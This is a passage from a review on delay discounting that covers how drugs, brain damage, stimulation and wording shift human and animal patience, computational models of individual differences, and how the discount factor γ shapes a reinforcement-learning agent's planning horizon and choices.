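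The researchers prefer a theory in which dopamine acting on D2 receptors draws people towards whatever is close, in space or in time. Blocking those receptors with haloperidol would then weaken the pull of immediate money. In a second task, participants squeezed a handle for money, and haloperidol cut their choice of the harder, better-paid option from 79 to 74 per cent. The theory would explain this drop as an effect on motivation alone, because neither option was closer. But the experiment did not vary closeness separately from delay, and the theory does not yet explain why dopamine-receptor blockers make rats less patient.

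Rats and people also do very different tasks. A rat has to wait through each delay, so a drug that makes waiting more unpleasant will look as if it raises k.

### Methylphenidate and waits that people sit through

Methylphenidate is the main drug treatment for ADHD. *Effects of methylphenidate on discounting of delayed rewards*, a 2009 trial, tested 49 children with ADHD on a placebo and on two doses of a long-acting form of the drug, equivalent to about 0.3 and 0.6 mg per kilogram three times a day. The children discounted less on the drug when they waited in real time for real money, but not when they made hypothetical choices.

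This fits an effect on delay aversion better than a fall in k, which should have changed both kinds of choice. But the hypothetical task may have been too noisy to reveal a small change.

In rats, methylphenidate's effect appears to come from dopamine rather than serotonin, another chemical messenger. *Methylphenidate, but not citalopram, decreases impulsive choice in rats* gave 12 rats a choice between a small drink almost immediately and one three times as large after 2 or 10 seconds. Without drugs, they chose the large drink 81 per cent of the time when the wait was 2 seconds and 13 per cent when it was 10. Methylphenidate made them more willing to wait. Citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, did not, at doses from 0.5 to 10 mg per kilogram.

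Lowering serotonin may still make people discount more steeply. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food, so researchers can reduce it for a few hours with a special diet. *Low-Serotonin Levels Increase Delayed Reward Discounting in Humans* (Schweighofer et al., 2008) reports that healthy volunteers on such a diet chose small, early rewards more often and had a higher estimated discount rate. Raising tryptophan did not have the opposite effect. The task involved short waits and continual updating of the rewards' value, so it is closer to the rat experiments than to a questionnaire about rewards next month.

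### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it with L-dopa or dopamine agonists such as pramipexole. Some patients on these drugs, particularly the agonists, begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. These impulse-control disorders are a striking sign that a dopamine drug can change what people pursue.

According to *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, patients with an impulse control disorder discount food and money more steeply than other patients. Several findings count against the idea that Parkinson's drugs raise k and that the higher k causes problems such as gambling. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a study in which medicated patients made more farsighted choices than unmedicated ones. They also report that single doses of 0.25 and 0.5 mg of pramipexole did not affect discounting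 in healthy volunteers, though patients take higher doses for years. And patients with compulsive sexual behaviour were willing to wait longer than others if it meant they could see erotic pictures for longer, which suggests that they want one kind of reward more, rather than caring less about the future in general.

The patients who began to gamble may also have discounted more steeply before they took any drug.

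### Brain damage and stimulation

Damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes near the midline, can make people much less patient. Sellitto, Ciaramelli and di Pellegrino (2010), in *Myopic Discounting of Future Rewards after Medial Orbitofrontal Damage in Humans*, found that patients with such damage discounted food, money and shopping vouchers more steeply than both healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Dissociable elements of human foresight*, had found no difference in discounting after damage to an overlapping area, although their patients thought less far into the future. Both studies were small, and the exact area of damage varied from patient to patient.

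People with damage to the hippocampus can lose both their memory of past events and the ability to imagine future ones. In *Future Decision-Making without Episodic Mental Time Travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012) tested a man with such damage, K.C. He could not imagine how he would spend a future reward or explain why he might wait for one, but his discount rate and his consistency were within the range of healthy people. Ordinary patience about money therefore doesn't require vivid images of the future. The result also complicates the link between memory and patience in older adults described earlier.

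Magnetic stimulation can disrupt a brain area for a few minutes in healthy people. Figner and colleagues (2010), in *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, used it on the outer part of the left frontal lobe, and people then chose immediate rewards more often. Stimulating the right side had no such effect. Left-side stimulation did not change choices between two delayed rewards or people's ratings of how attractive each reward was. Both should have changed if the stimulation had simply raised k. The area seems to help people act on the value they place on later rewards rather than set that value.

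Stimulation can also increase patience. *Balancing Risk and Reward* describes an experiment by Cho and co-workers in which stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex reduced discounting and raised dopamine release in the striatum. The experiment is one of the few to link a cortical area, dopamine and patience in the same people, but it doesn't establish that the dopamine caused the change in choices.

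### Imagining the future

Picturing the future may make other people more patient, even though K.C. could be patient without doing so. In experiments on episodic future thinking, participants describe events they expect in their own lives, such as a holiday in three months or a sister's wedding next year. They then imagine each event while choosing between money now and money on the date of that event. A control group usually imagines recent or unrelated events.

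*Experimental Reductions of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Choice* (Rung and Madden, 2018) reviews such experiments alongside many other attempts to make people and animals more patient. A later meta-analysis, *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, 2022), focuses on this method. Across 174 effects from 48 articles, the method made choices more farsighted by 0.44 of a standard deviation (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). Effects were larger when the imagined events were vivid and positive.

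Rung and Madden also object that participants may be trying to please the researcher, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just spent ten minutes describing their future can easily guess that the study is meant to make them patient. The usual control group describes something like last week's lunch, which takes similar imaginative effort but gives no such clue, so comparing the groups doesn't rule out a demand effect. Larger effects for vivid events don't rule it out either, since people who take the imagining seriously may also be keener to cooperate. Paying out one of the choices helps, because pleasing the researcher then costs the participant money today.

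People with amnesia could provide a better test. They can understand the hint but can't form the image, so any benefit would have to come from something other than imagination. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015) found that future events made healthy people more patient but not people with amnesia, whereas Kwan and co-workers (2015) found that future events could make people with amnesia more patient.

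### Changing the wording

A choice between $54 today and $80 in 30 days can also read "$54 today and $0 in 30 days, or $0 today and $80 in 30 days". The two versions offer the same money. In *The Hidden-Zero Effect*, Magen, Dweck and Gross (2008) found that people choose the later reward more often when the zeros are visible. The zeros remind them that taking the money now means getting nothing later.

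Wang and Monterosso favour wording that connects one decision to a general policy. A smoker who asks "shall I have this cigarette?" weighs a few minutes' pleasure against a negligible harm. Much more depends on the choice if they see it as evidence of whether they will keep smoking.

Hyperbolic discounting gives this advice a mathematical basis. Take the person in the first section with a k of 0.03, who prefers $54 now to $80 in 30 days. Suppose they will face the same choice every 60 days, seven times in all, and must decide now on one answer for all seven. Taking the early sum each time is worth $110 to them today, and waiting each time is worth $112, because in the later pairs both sums are far enough away that they value the larger one more. They therefore choose to wait, although their k has not changed. Bundling the choices would not change an exponential discounter's decision, because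 their preference between the two sums stays the same however far away the pair is.

A shift in choices after rewording is therefore weak evidence that a person's discount rate has changed. Abstinence is similarly weak evidence in treatment programmes that give smokers a small sum or prize for each day without a cigarette. Wang and Monterosso report that more smokers abstain throughout treatment under these programmes, but the programmes work by rewarding abstinence immediately, so smokers don't have to value the future more in order to abstain.

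### Acute stress

Stress might make people prefer immediate rewards. A meta-analysis of 16 studies by Fields and co-workers (2014) found a moderate to large link between stress and steeper discounting. But many of the studies measured stress with questionnaires about people's lives, and people under long-term stress also tend to be poorer.

*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 effects from 11 studies, all of which caused stress in the laboratory. Stressed participants either held a hand in ice-cold water or gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of judges. Participants made choices about money within two hours. Discounting in the stressed and unstressed groups differed by .18 of a standard deviation, which could be due to chance. Real payments, the type of stress and the participants' sex made no detectable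 difference to this result.

The confidence interval runs from .57 in one direction to .20 in the other, so the title is too strong. The data are compatible with an effect in one direction as large as that of imagining the future. An average over two hours could also hide a brief effect. In two experiments that Sarmiento and colleagues reviewed, 10 mg of hydrocortisone, a form of the stress hormone cortisol, made people prefer earlier rewards after 15 minutes but not after about three hours.

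### The shifts beside the spread between people

The table puts the human results on one scale, assuming a typical half-value delay of 192 days and a standard deviation of 2.05 in ln k, as in the foraging study. For amisulpride and future thinking, it treats the standardized difference as a difference in ln k. The row for wording is an illustration, because wording experiments usually report choices rather than k. It shows the effect of new wording that changes two of the 27 answers on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, where each extra choice of the later reward lowers ln k by about 0.31.

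| Change | Shift in standard deviations | k multiplied by | New half-value delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-dopa, Pine and colleagues | 0.28 less patient | 1.8 | 107 days |
| L-dopa, Smith and colleagues | 0.11 more patient | 0.8 | 240 days |
| Haloperidol, Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues | 0.31 more patient | 0.53 | 361 days |
| Amisulpride, the positive study | 0.58 more patient | 0.30 | 1.7 years |
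| Wording that changes 2 of 27 answers | 0.30 more patient | 0.54 | 354 days |
| Imagining future events | 0.44 more patient | 0.41 | 1.3 years |
| A person one standard deviation more patient | 1 | 0.13 | 4.1 years |

With a standard deviation of 1.3, imagining the future would multiply k by 0.56, and amisulpride would multiply it by 0.47. On either assumption, one pill or a few minutes of imagining can change the typical half-value delay by a factor of about two, and a change of wording might do the same. That is a large effect for such a small intervention, but it is much smaller than the 60-fold difference in k between people one standard deviation above the middle and people one standard deviation below it. Even among Pine and colleagues' participants, k on placebo varied 22-fold, excluding one person whose answers were inconsistent.

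These experiments don't show that people differ in patience because they differ in dopamine. *Individual Differences in Dopamine Are Associated with Reward Discounting in Clinical Groups* used brain scans of 144 healthy adults and found that the availability of D2-like receptors was unrelated to how steeply they discounted delayed money. A meta-analysis of 307 people found much the same for dopamine measures in general. Among people with addictions, those with lower dopamine measures discounted more steeply, while the relationship was reversed in Parkinson's disease, obesity and ADHD. A drug can therefore change patience by pushing a setting outside its usual range, even if that setting explains little of the ordinary variation between people.

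### Whether the changes last

Nearly all these experiments measured discounting within minutes or hours of the treatment. A single dose of L-dopa wears off the same day, and an imagined holiday can affect choices only while the person is thinking about it.

Long exposure to a drug may have a different effect from the immediate one. Methylphenidate makes rats more patient while they are on it, but *Adolescent Exposure to Methylphenidate Increases Impulsive Choice Later in Life* found that rats given it when young discounted more steeply long after it had stopped. Rats on the two middle doses, 2 and 4 mg per kilogram, differed from untreated rats by about one standard deviation. The lowest and highest doses had small effects (.13 and .33). With about eight rats in each group, the confidence interval around a difference of one standard deviation runs from about zero to two, so the result justifies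 a larger study but not a change in how doctors treat children.

Training has given more hopeful results in rats. Renda and Madden (2016) gave young rats months of practice with delayed food and found that they still made fewer impulsive choices four months later. In people, Bickel and colleagues (2011) reported that working-memory exercises reduced discounting in a trial of 27 adults in treatment for stimulant addiction, but with so few participants, the measured benefit could easily be too large.

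Even a lasting change in discounting might have little effect outside the laboratory. By the IMAGEN estimate, a permanent shift as large as the one produced by imagining the future would keep at most about 2 in 100 teenagers from starting to smoke.

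## Computational models of why people differ

Someone's k summarizes their choices but doesn't identify what produced them, so a drug, a vivid image and a change of wording can each shift it, although they presumably act on different things. Two people could differ in how heavily they discount the future, but also in how they plan, how much they trust the future, how long a delay feels to them or how randomly they choose.

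### One discount factor

In the simplest model, people differ in γ, the discount factor of reinforcement learning. A learning program assigns each situation a value V, its prediction of the reward still to come, and corrects that value after every step. The correction depends on the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received. If γ is low, a distant reward adds almost nothing to the value of much earlier situations. With γ at 0.99 per day, a reward loses half its value in 69 days, and at 0.998 it takes 346 days. A higher γ makes the program more patient, but a γ very close to 1 makes prediction harder and learning slower, according to *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a teaching text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST).

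Programmers usually set γ by hand. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, proposed that the brain sets it with serotonin. In his scheme, dopamine carries the error δ, noradrenaline controls the randomness of choices, and acetylcholine the speed of learning. A person with less serotonin activity would have a lower γ and discount every kind of reward more steeply.

Some animal evidence supports this. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment in which rats with damaged serotonin systems were less willing to wait for larger rewards than undamaged rats. Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021), in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, review experiments that use light to switch serotonin neurons on or off in mice. Switching the neurons on made mice wait longer for food, and switching them off at the moment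 of choice made the mice take the smaller, earlier reward more often. The evidence in people is mixed. The low-serotonin diet described earlier made volunteers less patient in a task with short waits, but in *Serotonin depletion induces ‘waiting impulsivity’* the same kind of diet had no effect on answers to a discounting questionnaire.

If serotonin raised γ, a mouse would value later food more, however it had to earn the food. *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions* (Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, mice had to keep their noses in a food port for up to 10 seconds, and in the other they had to press a lever up to 64 times. Activating serotonin neurons made the mice wait longer, but it had only a slight effect on pressing, which appeared only in some analyses. Inhibiting the neurons shortened the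 waiting and left the pressing unchanged. Each experiment used only five to eight mice, so it could have missed a modest effect on pressing. Still, the results suggest that serotonin has more to do with tolerating a wait than with the value of later rewards.

Doya has since revised the theory. In his group's experiments, activating serotonin neurons in mice lengthened waiting most when food was likely but its timing was uncertain. Doya and colleagues found this hard to reproduce with a model based on average discounted reward. A model in which serotonin makes the mouse overconfident that food will arrive worked better. They now suggest that serotonin signals the available time and resources, and so deepens planning and slows learning as well as making discounting shallower.

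A single γ also produces the wrong curve. It makes discounting exponential, whereas people's choices usually follow a hyperbola.

### A mixture of discount factors

Many exponential curves can average out to a hyperbola. Suppose the brain values a reward at many exponential rates at once. With λ for a rate (λ = −ln γ), each component gives the reward a fraction e^(−λD) of its full value after a delay D. If the rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are common and high ones rare, the average is:

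∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + D) = 1/(1 + kD)

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) takes this result from earlier work by Sozou. The average falls fast at first because the steep components lose their value within days. After that, almost all the remaining value comes from the shallow components, so the decline slows. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a more flexible family of curves, the average is the same hyperbola with an extra exponent that the age comparisons used.

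In this model, k is the mean of the mixture, so two people with the same components can differ in k if they weight them differently. Suppose both have one component with a rate of 0.1 per day and another with a rate of 0.001 per day. The first person weights them equally, and the second gives the steeper component a weight of 20 per cent. The first person values $80 in 30 days at $41 today, which implies a k of 0.032. The second values it at $63, which implies a k of 0.009.

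Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built such a mixture into a simulated animal. Many small learners, each with its own discount factor drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, voted on every action. Each learner discounted exponentially, but the animal's choices followed a hyperbola. A few dozen learners were enough to match a hyperbola closely.

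Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found signs of a mixture in real dopamine neurons. Mice learned that four smells predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.4 seconds, and the researchers recorded how strongly 50 neurons responded to each smell. An exponential described individual neurons better than a hyperbola, but the neurons' discount rates differed widely. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward loses half its value in 1.2 seconds at the average factor, 0.7 seconds at one standard deviation below it, and 2.7 seconds at one above. The researchers also recorded 43 neurons while the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks correlated at .45, which suggests that the discount factor is partly a fixed property of each cell.

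The same study used simulated agents to show why this variety might be useful. With a γ of 0.9, one unit of reward after 2 steps and four units after 15 steps have almost the same value, so an agent with that γ alone can hardly tell them apart:

| Discount factor | 1 unit after 2 steps | 4 units after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 3.44 |

The pattern across the three discount factors reveals both the size of the reward and its timing. Masset and colleagues compared agents with these three factors to agents with the same factor three times. The mixed agents were better at reporting when a reward would come, even before they had finished learning. They were also better at working out its hyperbolic value, and at estimating its value after a single run with random small rewards along the way. Fedus and colleagues also found that learning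 values for many discount factors at once often improved a strong program for playing video games, even when the program did not discount hyperbolically.

None of this yet explains differences between individuals. Masset and colleagues suggest that genes or development could bias the mixture and make an animal impulsive or excessively patient. But the discount factors of the mice's neurons were unrelated to how much the mice licked in anticipation of the water, which was the study's measure of the animals' discounting. The delays were also under ten seconds, while questionnaires for people use delays of months.

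Experience may change the mixture too. Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes a companion study in mice, which also found dopamine neurons that favoured immediate rewards and others more sensitive to delayed ones. When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to delayed rewards, though their relative roles stayed the same. If human neurons behave similarly, someone who has rarely been rewarded for waiting could discount more steeply than someone with the same genes who has been rewarded for it more often.

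Serotonin could then affect patience by changing the weights in the mixture instead of setting a single γ. In *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*, 12 people had brain scans after drinks containing no tryptophan, a normal amount or extra. The review *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception* reports that low serotonin increased activity in the ventral striatum, which is associated with short-term reward prediction.

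### Habit and planning

Another group of models explains patience by how people estimate the value of their actions. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after the outcome, much as habits form. The effect of a distant reward has to spread back through the chain of earlier actions, which often takes many repetitions. A model-based planner learns which actions lead to which situations and simulates the consequences before choosing. It can therefore pursue a distant reward as soon as it knows which actions lead to it.

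*Time in mind* (Kinley, 2023) compared the two in a simulated waiting task. At every step, the agent could take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one, with a slight risk that waiting would end in nothing. Kinley set γ to 1, so neither agent had any discounting built in. The agents could still become impatient, because an agent learns the value of the large reward only by passing up the small one, and it passes up the small one less often as it learns more about that reward.

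With the standard settings, the model-free agent waited less often than the planner, which fits the idea that planning makes people patient. Kinley could reverse this result by changing the settings so that the model-free agent credited a whole chain of past actions at once and the planner was less sure where its actions would lead. The differences were small in both versions. A person could therefore be impatient because they rely on habit, or because they plan with a poor understanding of where their actions will lead.

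The planning account predicts that people who plan more discount less. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017), in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*, tested this in 168 people. They measured planning with a game in which each of two pictures usually leads to its own second pair of pictures, but occasionally leads to the other picture's pair. After a win that follows one of these rare detours, a player acting from habit tends to repeat the first picture because it was followed by a win, while a planner switches to the other picture because it is more likely to lead back to the winning pair.

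Solway and colleagues analysed the data in 24 ways and found no relationship between planning and discounting in any of them. A simple correlation test with 168 people would detect a true correlation of .25 about nine times in ten, but one of .1 only about a quarter of the time. For 117 of the participants, the two tests could be nearly two years apart, which would weaken any link, but the other 51 took both on the same day and also showed no link. The game may also be a poor measure of how people plan for next year, since it takes seconds and involves only two steps.

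Solway and colleagues also give a reason why good planners might not be patient. Simulating the future makes a later reward more attractive only if the future looks good. Someone who accurately foresees debt or illness may have good reason to take the money now.

The effect of imagining the future may be weaker evidence for the planning account than it first appears. In Kinley's model, imagining the future could make the planner almost arbitrarily patient by making the later reward seem more certain. But Kinley's experiments contradicted key predictions of the idea that people enjoy the later reward in advance. Kinley instead proposes that imagining an event makes an abstract reward such as money more noticeable, and that people's beliefs and attitudes about the reward then determine how much they want it. This would be easier to reconcile with the man who was patient even though he could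 not imagine his future.

### Doubt about the future

People may also prefer money now because the later payment might never come. If a promise has a known chance λ of failing per day, the chance that it survives a delay D is e^(−λD), so someone who cares only about whether the money arrives will discount exponentially. If they don't know λ, they have to average e^(−λD) over its possible values. If those values follow an exponential distribution, the integral is the one derived above and again gives 1/(1 + kD), where k is the average risk the person expects.

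The risk per day appears to fall with time because a promise that has lasted a year was probably safe from the beginning. This could explain the preference reversals described earlier. Fedus and colleagues use the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Waiting the extra day seems risky now, but much less so if the promise has already held for a year.

Even a guaranteed payment requires a forecast, because its value depends on what the person will need and enjoy when it arrives. Suppose someone's forecast of a reward's value is right on average but has random error, with a variance of σ² for each day of delay. Suppose also that, before thinking about it, they expect rewards to be worth about zero, with a variance of s². Under the standard rule for combining a noisy signal with a prior expectation, their estimate will on average be:

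V = A · s² / (s² + σ²D) = A / (1 + (σ²/s²)·D)

This is a hyperbola with k = σ²/s², even though the person doesn't mind waiting. Economists call this as-if discounting. The model predicts that people who forecast better will look more patient, and that people will look more patient about a future they know well.

### How long a delay feels

A month may feel like much more than half of two months. Suppose the felt length of a delay is ln(1 + aD)/a, which grows more slowly as D increases, and that a person discounts exponentially at a rate r per unit of felt time. The reward then keeps this fraction of its value:

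e^(−r·ln(1 + aD)/a) = (1 + aD)^(−r/a)

When r equals a, this is the ordinary hyperbola. Otherwise it is the hyperbola with an extra exponent, like the gamma mixture. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the shape of a person's curve whether it comes from a mixture of rates or a distorted sense of time.

People for whom delays feel longer will look less patient. If $80 in 100 days is worth $40 to one person, it will be worth $20 to someone who values felt time in the same way but feels every delay as twice as long. Findings on serotonin are hard to reconcile with this explanation. According to *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception*, most of the studies of immediate timing that found an effect suggest that more serotonin speeds up the internal clock. A faster clock should make a wait feel longer and reduce patience, but activating serotonin neurons made mice wait longer.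 But those timing studies used short intervals, and the felt length of three months may depend on something else.

### Random choices

Most models of choice allow for some randomness. A common formula for the chance of waiting is:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_later − V_now)))

β is called the inverse temperature, and Doya suggested that noradrenaline controls it. When β is high, the person nearly always picks the option they value more. When it is zero, they pick at random.

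Random answers pull scores towards the middle of a test, so they make patient people look less patient and impatient people look more patient. Suppose someone would choose the later reward on 21 of the MCQ's 27 items but answers a quarter of the items at random. They will choose it on about 19 on average, and a k based on the share of later choices will be too high by a factor of about 1.8. Someone who would choose the later reward on only 6 items will choose it on about 8, and their k will be too low by a factor of 1.8.

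Researchers can estimate β and k together if they have enough choices from each person. The volunteers on the low-serotonin diet, for example, chose no more variably than usual, so randomness does not explain their impatience.

### Reward per unit of time

In the models so far, discounting reflects something about the person. It can also follow from the task if the aim is to collect as much reward as possible per unit of time. Suppose each opportunity to choose comes after a gap T, during which there is nothing else to earn. Taking an immediate reward V every time yields V/T, and waiting for A yields A/(T + D). The two are equal when:

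V = A·T / (T + D) = A / (1 + D/T)

This is the hyperbola with k = 1/T. An animal that gets a new opportunity every 10 seconds should have a k of 0.1 per second, and one that gets an opportunity every 100 seconds should have a k of 0.01.

The children's task that offers one point after 2 seconds or two points after 30 shows how much this can matter. If the session has a fixed length and the pause between rounds is shorter than 26 seconds, a child earns more by always taking the single point. If the number of rounds is fixed, the child always earns more by waiting. A child who misunderstands which rule applies could look impatient while trying to earn as much as possible.

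What someone could earn elsewhere matters too. If they can earn c per unit of time during the gap but not while waiting for the reward, the value becomes:

V = (A − cD) / (1 + D/T)

People with more rewarding ways to spend the time will therefore look less patient.

Animals follow this theory closely when accepting or rejecting a single offer, but they take the earlier reward too often when choosing between two. They may underestimate the time between opportunities. That would make k too high but would not affect accepting or rejecting, which depends only on whether the offer gives more reward per second than the alternative (A/D > c).

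*Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (2002) proposes another role for serotonin, in which its background level signals the long-run average reward. On its own, a signal of higher average reward should make time seem more valuable and waiting less worthwhile, which is the opposite of what happened in the mice.

Reward rate poorly explains how people answer money questionnaires. As Solway and colleagues note, animals usually face the same choice many times, while each human choice is new. Waiting for a later payment also takes none of the person's time. Under the theory, a half-value delay of 192 days would make sense only if waiting for one payment ruled out other opportunities, and those opportunities arrived about every 192 days.

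### One discount rate with two causes

Suppose Ana and Ben both have a k of 0.01 per day, so each values $80 in 100 days at $40 now. Ana is sure the money will come, but her brain averages many exponential rates with a mean of 0.01 per day. Ben would value the $80 in full if he were sure of getting it, but he doubts it will arrive, and the risks he considers possible also have a mean of 0.01 per day. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so their answers would match at every sum and delay.

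Now the experimenter pays the $80 into a locked account in each person's name, and both are certain that it will open in 100 days. Ben's value rises to $80 and his k falls to zero, while Ana's value stays at $40. Without the account, a drug that halved all the exponential rates in the brain would lower Ana's k to 0.005 and raise her value to $53, but Ben's value would stay at $40. If a trial gave the drug to a mixed group, the average effect would be moderate and would match neither Ana's nor Ben's.

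### Which accounts fit the evidence

Polygenic inheritance is compatible with all these accounts, but the genetic overlap with intelligence and education helps distinguish between them. The forecasting account predicts this overlap, because people who reason better should make more accurate forecasts. Randomness could also contribute, if people with weaker reasoning answer less consistently and score on the patient side of the test's midpoint. A discount factor set by serotonin gives no particular reason to expect the overlap. But poor forecasting can't be the whole explanation, because some of the genetic links with smoking and unplanned behaviour remained after researchers adjusted for the genetics of cognition.

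The experiments count against a single fixed γ, since wording and imagined events changed choices within minutes. Changes in weights or forecasts could happen that fast. A mixture also helps to explain why magnetic stimulation of the left frontal lobe affected only choices that included an immediate reward. In the example with two components, raising the steep component's weight from 20 to 50 per cent increases the premium needed to wait 30 days instead of taking an immediate reward from 27 to 96 per cent. For a choice between 30 and 60 days, the premium rises only from 4 to 8 per cent, which a small experiment could easily miss. However, the change in weights should also have made delayed rewards less attractive, and people's ratings did not change.

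The mixture's flexibility is also its main weakness. With the right weights it can reproduce almost any smooth discount curve and almost any shift, so a good fit to someone's choices is weak evidence that their brain works this way. The forecasting account is easier to falsify. It predicts that people who forecast their own future needs and enjoyment more accurately should have a lower k, even among people of equal intelligence.

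## How a discount parameter changes a learning agent's behaviour

Researchers have to infer a person's discount rate from choices, but the programmer of a reinforcement-learning agent sets the discount factor γ directly and can repeat the training with another value. The agent acts in steps and may receive a reward R after each one. It learns to maximize the return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

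G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

### The planning horizon

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Its return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and multiplying this sum by γ removes the first term, so γS = S − 1. Therefore:

S = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ at .99, the endless stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards. Researchers call this number, 1/(1 − γ), the agent's planning horizon. Rewards more than 100 steps away still make up 37 per cent of the stream's value, so the agent does not ignore everything beyond its horizon.

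The slope of this formula shows how much the horizon changes with γ:

dS/dγ = 1 / (1 − γ)²

An agent with discount parameter γ has a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the rate at which the horizon grows with γ is the square of the horizon. At γ = .9 the horizon is 10 steps, and raising γ by .001 adds about a tenth of a step. At .99 the same increase adds about 11 steps, and at .999 it makes the horizon infinite. Raising γ from .99 to .995, about half a per cent, doubles the horizon from 100 steps to 200.

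### Human rates on the same scale

If each step is a day, an exponential discounter with a half-value delay of h days has γ = 2^(−1/h). The table gives γ for some of the human delays from earlier sections, including the two ends of the MCQ ladder. People's discount curves are closer to hyperbolas than to exponentials, so each γ matches a person's discounting only at the half-value delay.

| Half-value delay | γ per day | Horizon |
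|---|---|---|
| 4 days | .8409 | 6 days |
| 25 days | .9727 | 37 days |
| 192 days | .9964 | 277 days |
| 1 year | .9981 | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | .9991 | 2.9 years |
| 4.1 years | .9995 | 5.9 years |
| 17 years | .9999 | 25 years |

Doubling the half-value delay from one year to two changes γ by only about .001. Everyone from the typical adult in the foraging study, with a half-value delay of 192 days, to the most patient end of the MCQ has a γ between .9964 and .9999. On this scale, human patience looks extremely sensitive to γ.

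Like k, γ has a unit, so a programmer who shortens the steps and leaves γ alone makes the agent less patient.

### Proportional changes

The picture reverses if the discount rate changes by a percentage of itself. Under the hyperbola V = A/(1 + kD), the change in value per unit of ln k is:

dV/d(ln k) = −A·kD / (1 + kD)²

A reward of size A at delay D keeps a share s = 1/(1 + kD) of its value, where k is the discount parameter. A small change in ln k changes that value by about A·s(1 − s) times the change in ln k. The effect is largest when s is a half, where A·s(1 − s) is a quarter of the reward. A 10 per cent change in k changes ln k by about 0.1, so it moves the value by at most about 2.5 per cent of the reward. For example, $80 at a person's half-value delay is worth $40, and raising k by 10 per cent lowers this to $38.10. The effect is even smaller for rewards that are very near or very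 far away.

Exponential discounting gives a similar result. A 10 per cent change in the discount rate changes the discounted value by at most about 4 per cent of the undiscounted reward, because the value changes by at most 1/e (37 per cent) of that reward per unit change in the natural logarithm of the rate.

Whether an agent's patience is sensitive to its discount parameter depends on whether a small difference means a small proportional change in the rate, 1 − γ, or a small absolute change in γ. Suppose an agent should have a γ of .995 and a horizon of 200 steps. If its rate is off by up to 10 per cent, the horizon will be between 182 and 222 steps. If γ is off by .01, the horizon could fall to 67 steps, or γ could exceed 1, which would make later rewards count for more than earlier ones.

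### Thresholds

A smooth change in value can still produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose an agent can have 10 now or 15 after 100 steps. It is indifferent when 15γ^100 = 10, which gives:

γ = (2/3)^(1/100) ≈ .996

When γ is .995, the later reward is worth 9.1, so the agent takes the 10. When γ is .997, the later reward is worth 11.1, so the agent waits. Changing γ between 0 and .995 does not affect this choice.

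Making an agent more patient by raising its discount parameter, γ, can change its choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small problem in which the agent takes one branch when γ is very low or very high and the other branch in between. A delayed loss can have this effect. Suppose an agent can take 10 now, or gain 25 after 10 steps and then lose 20 after 50. Below a γ of about .914, it takes the 10 because the larger gain is too far off. Between .914 and .991, it chooses the 25 because the discounted gain minus the discounted loss is worth more than 10. Above .991, the loss counts for enough that the agent takes the 10 again.

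*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns that discounting can even stop an agent from reaching its goal. For example, a robot might receive a penalty of 1 per step for standing still, or 3 per step for walking to a charging point five steps away, where all penalties end. Without discounting, the total penalty is 15 for walking and unlimited for standing still forever. With γ at .9, the total is 12.3 for walking but only 10 for standing still forever. The robot stays where it is at any γ below about .922.

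Experiments also show that changing the discount parameter, γ, sharply changes results in some tasks and not in others. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that values gaining information with one that plans only for reward. In two tasks that required several observations, the agents behaved alike when γ was .9. At .99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher in one task and 22 points higher in the other. Most of this change came between .95 and .99, as the horizon grew from 20 steps to 100. In a third, simpler task, both agents succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every γ from .9 to 1.

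### Where the best policy stops changing

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. In a problem with finitely many situations and actions, the best policy stops changing once γ rises past a certain value below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call this value the Blackwell discount factor, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that some policy is best for every γ close enough to 1.

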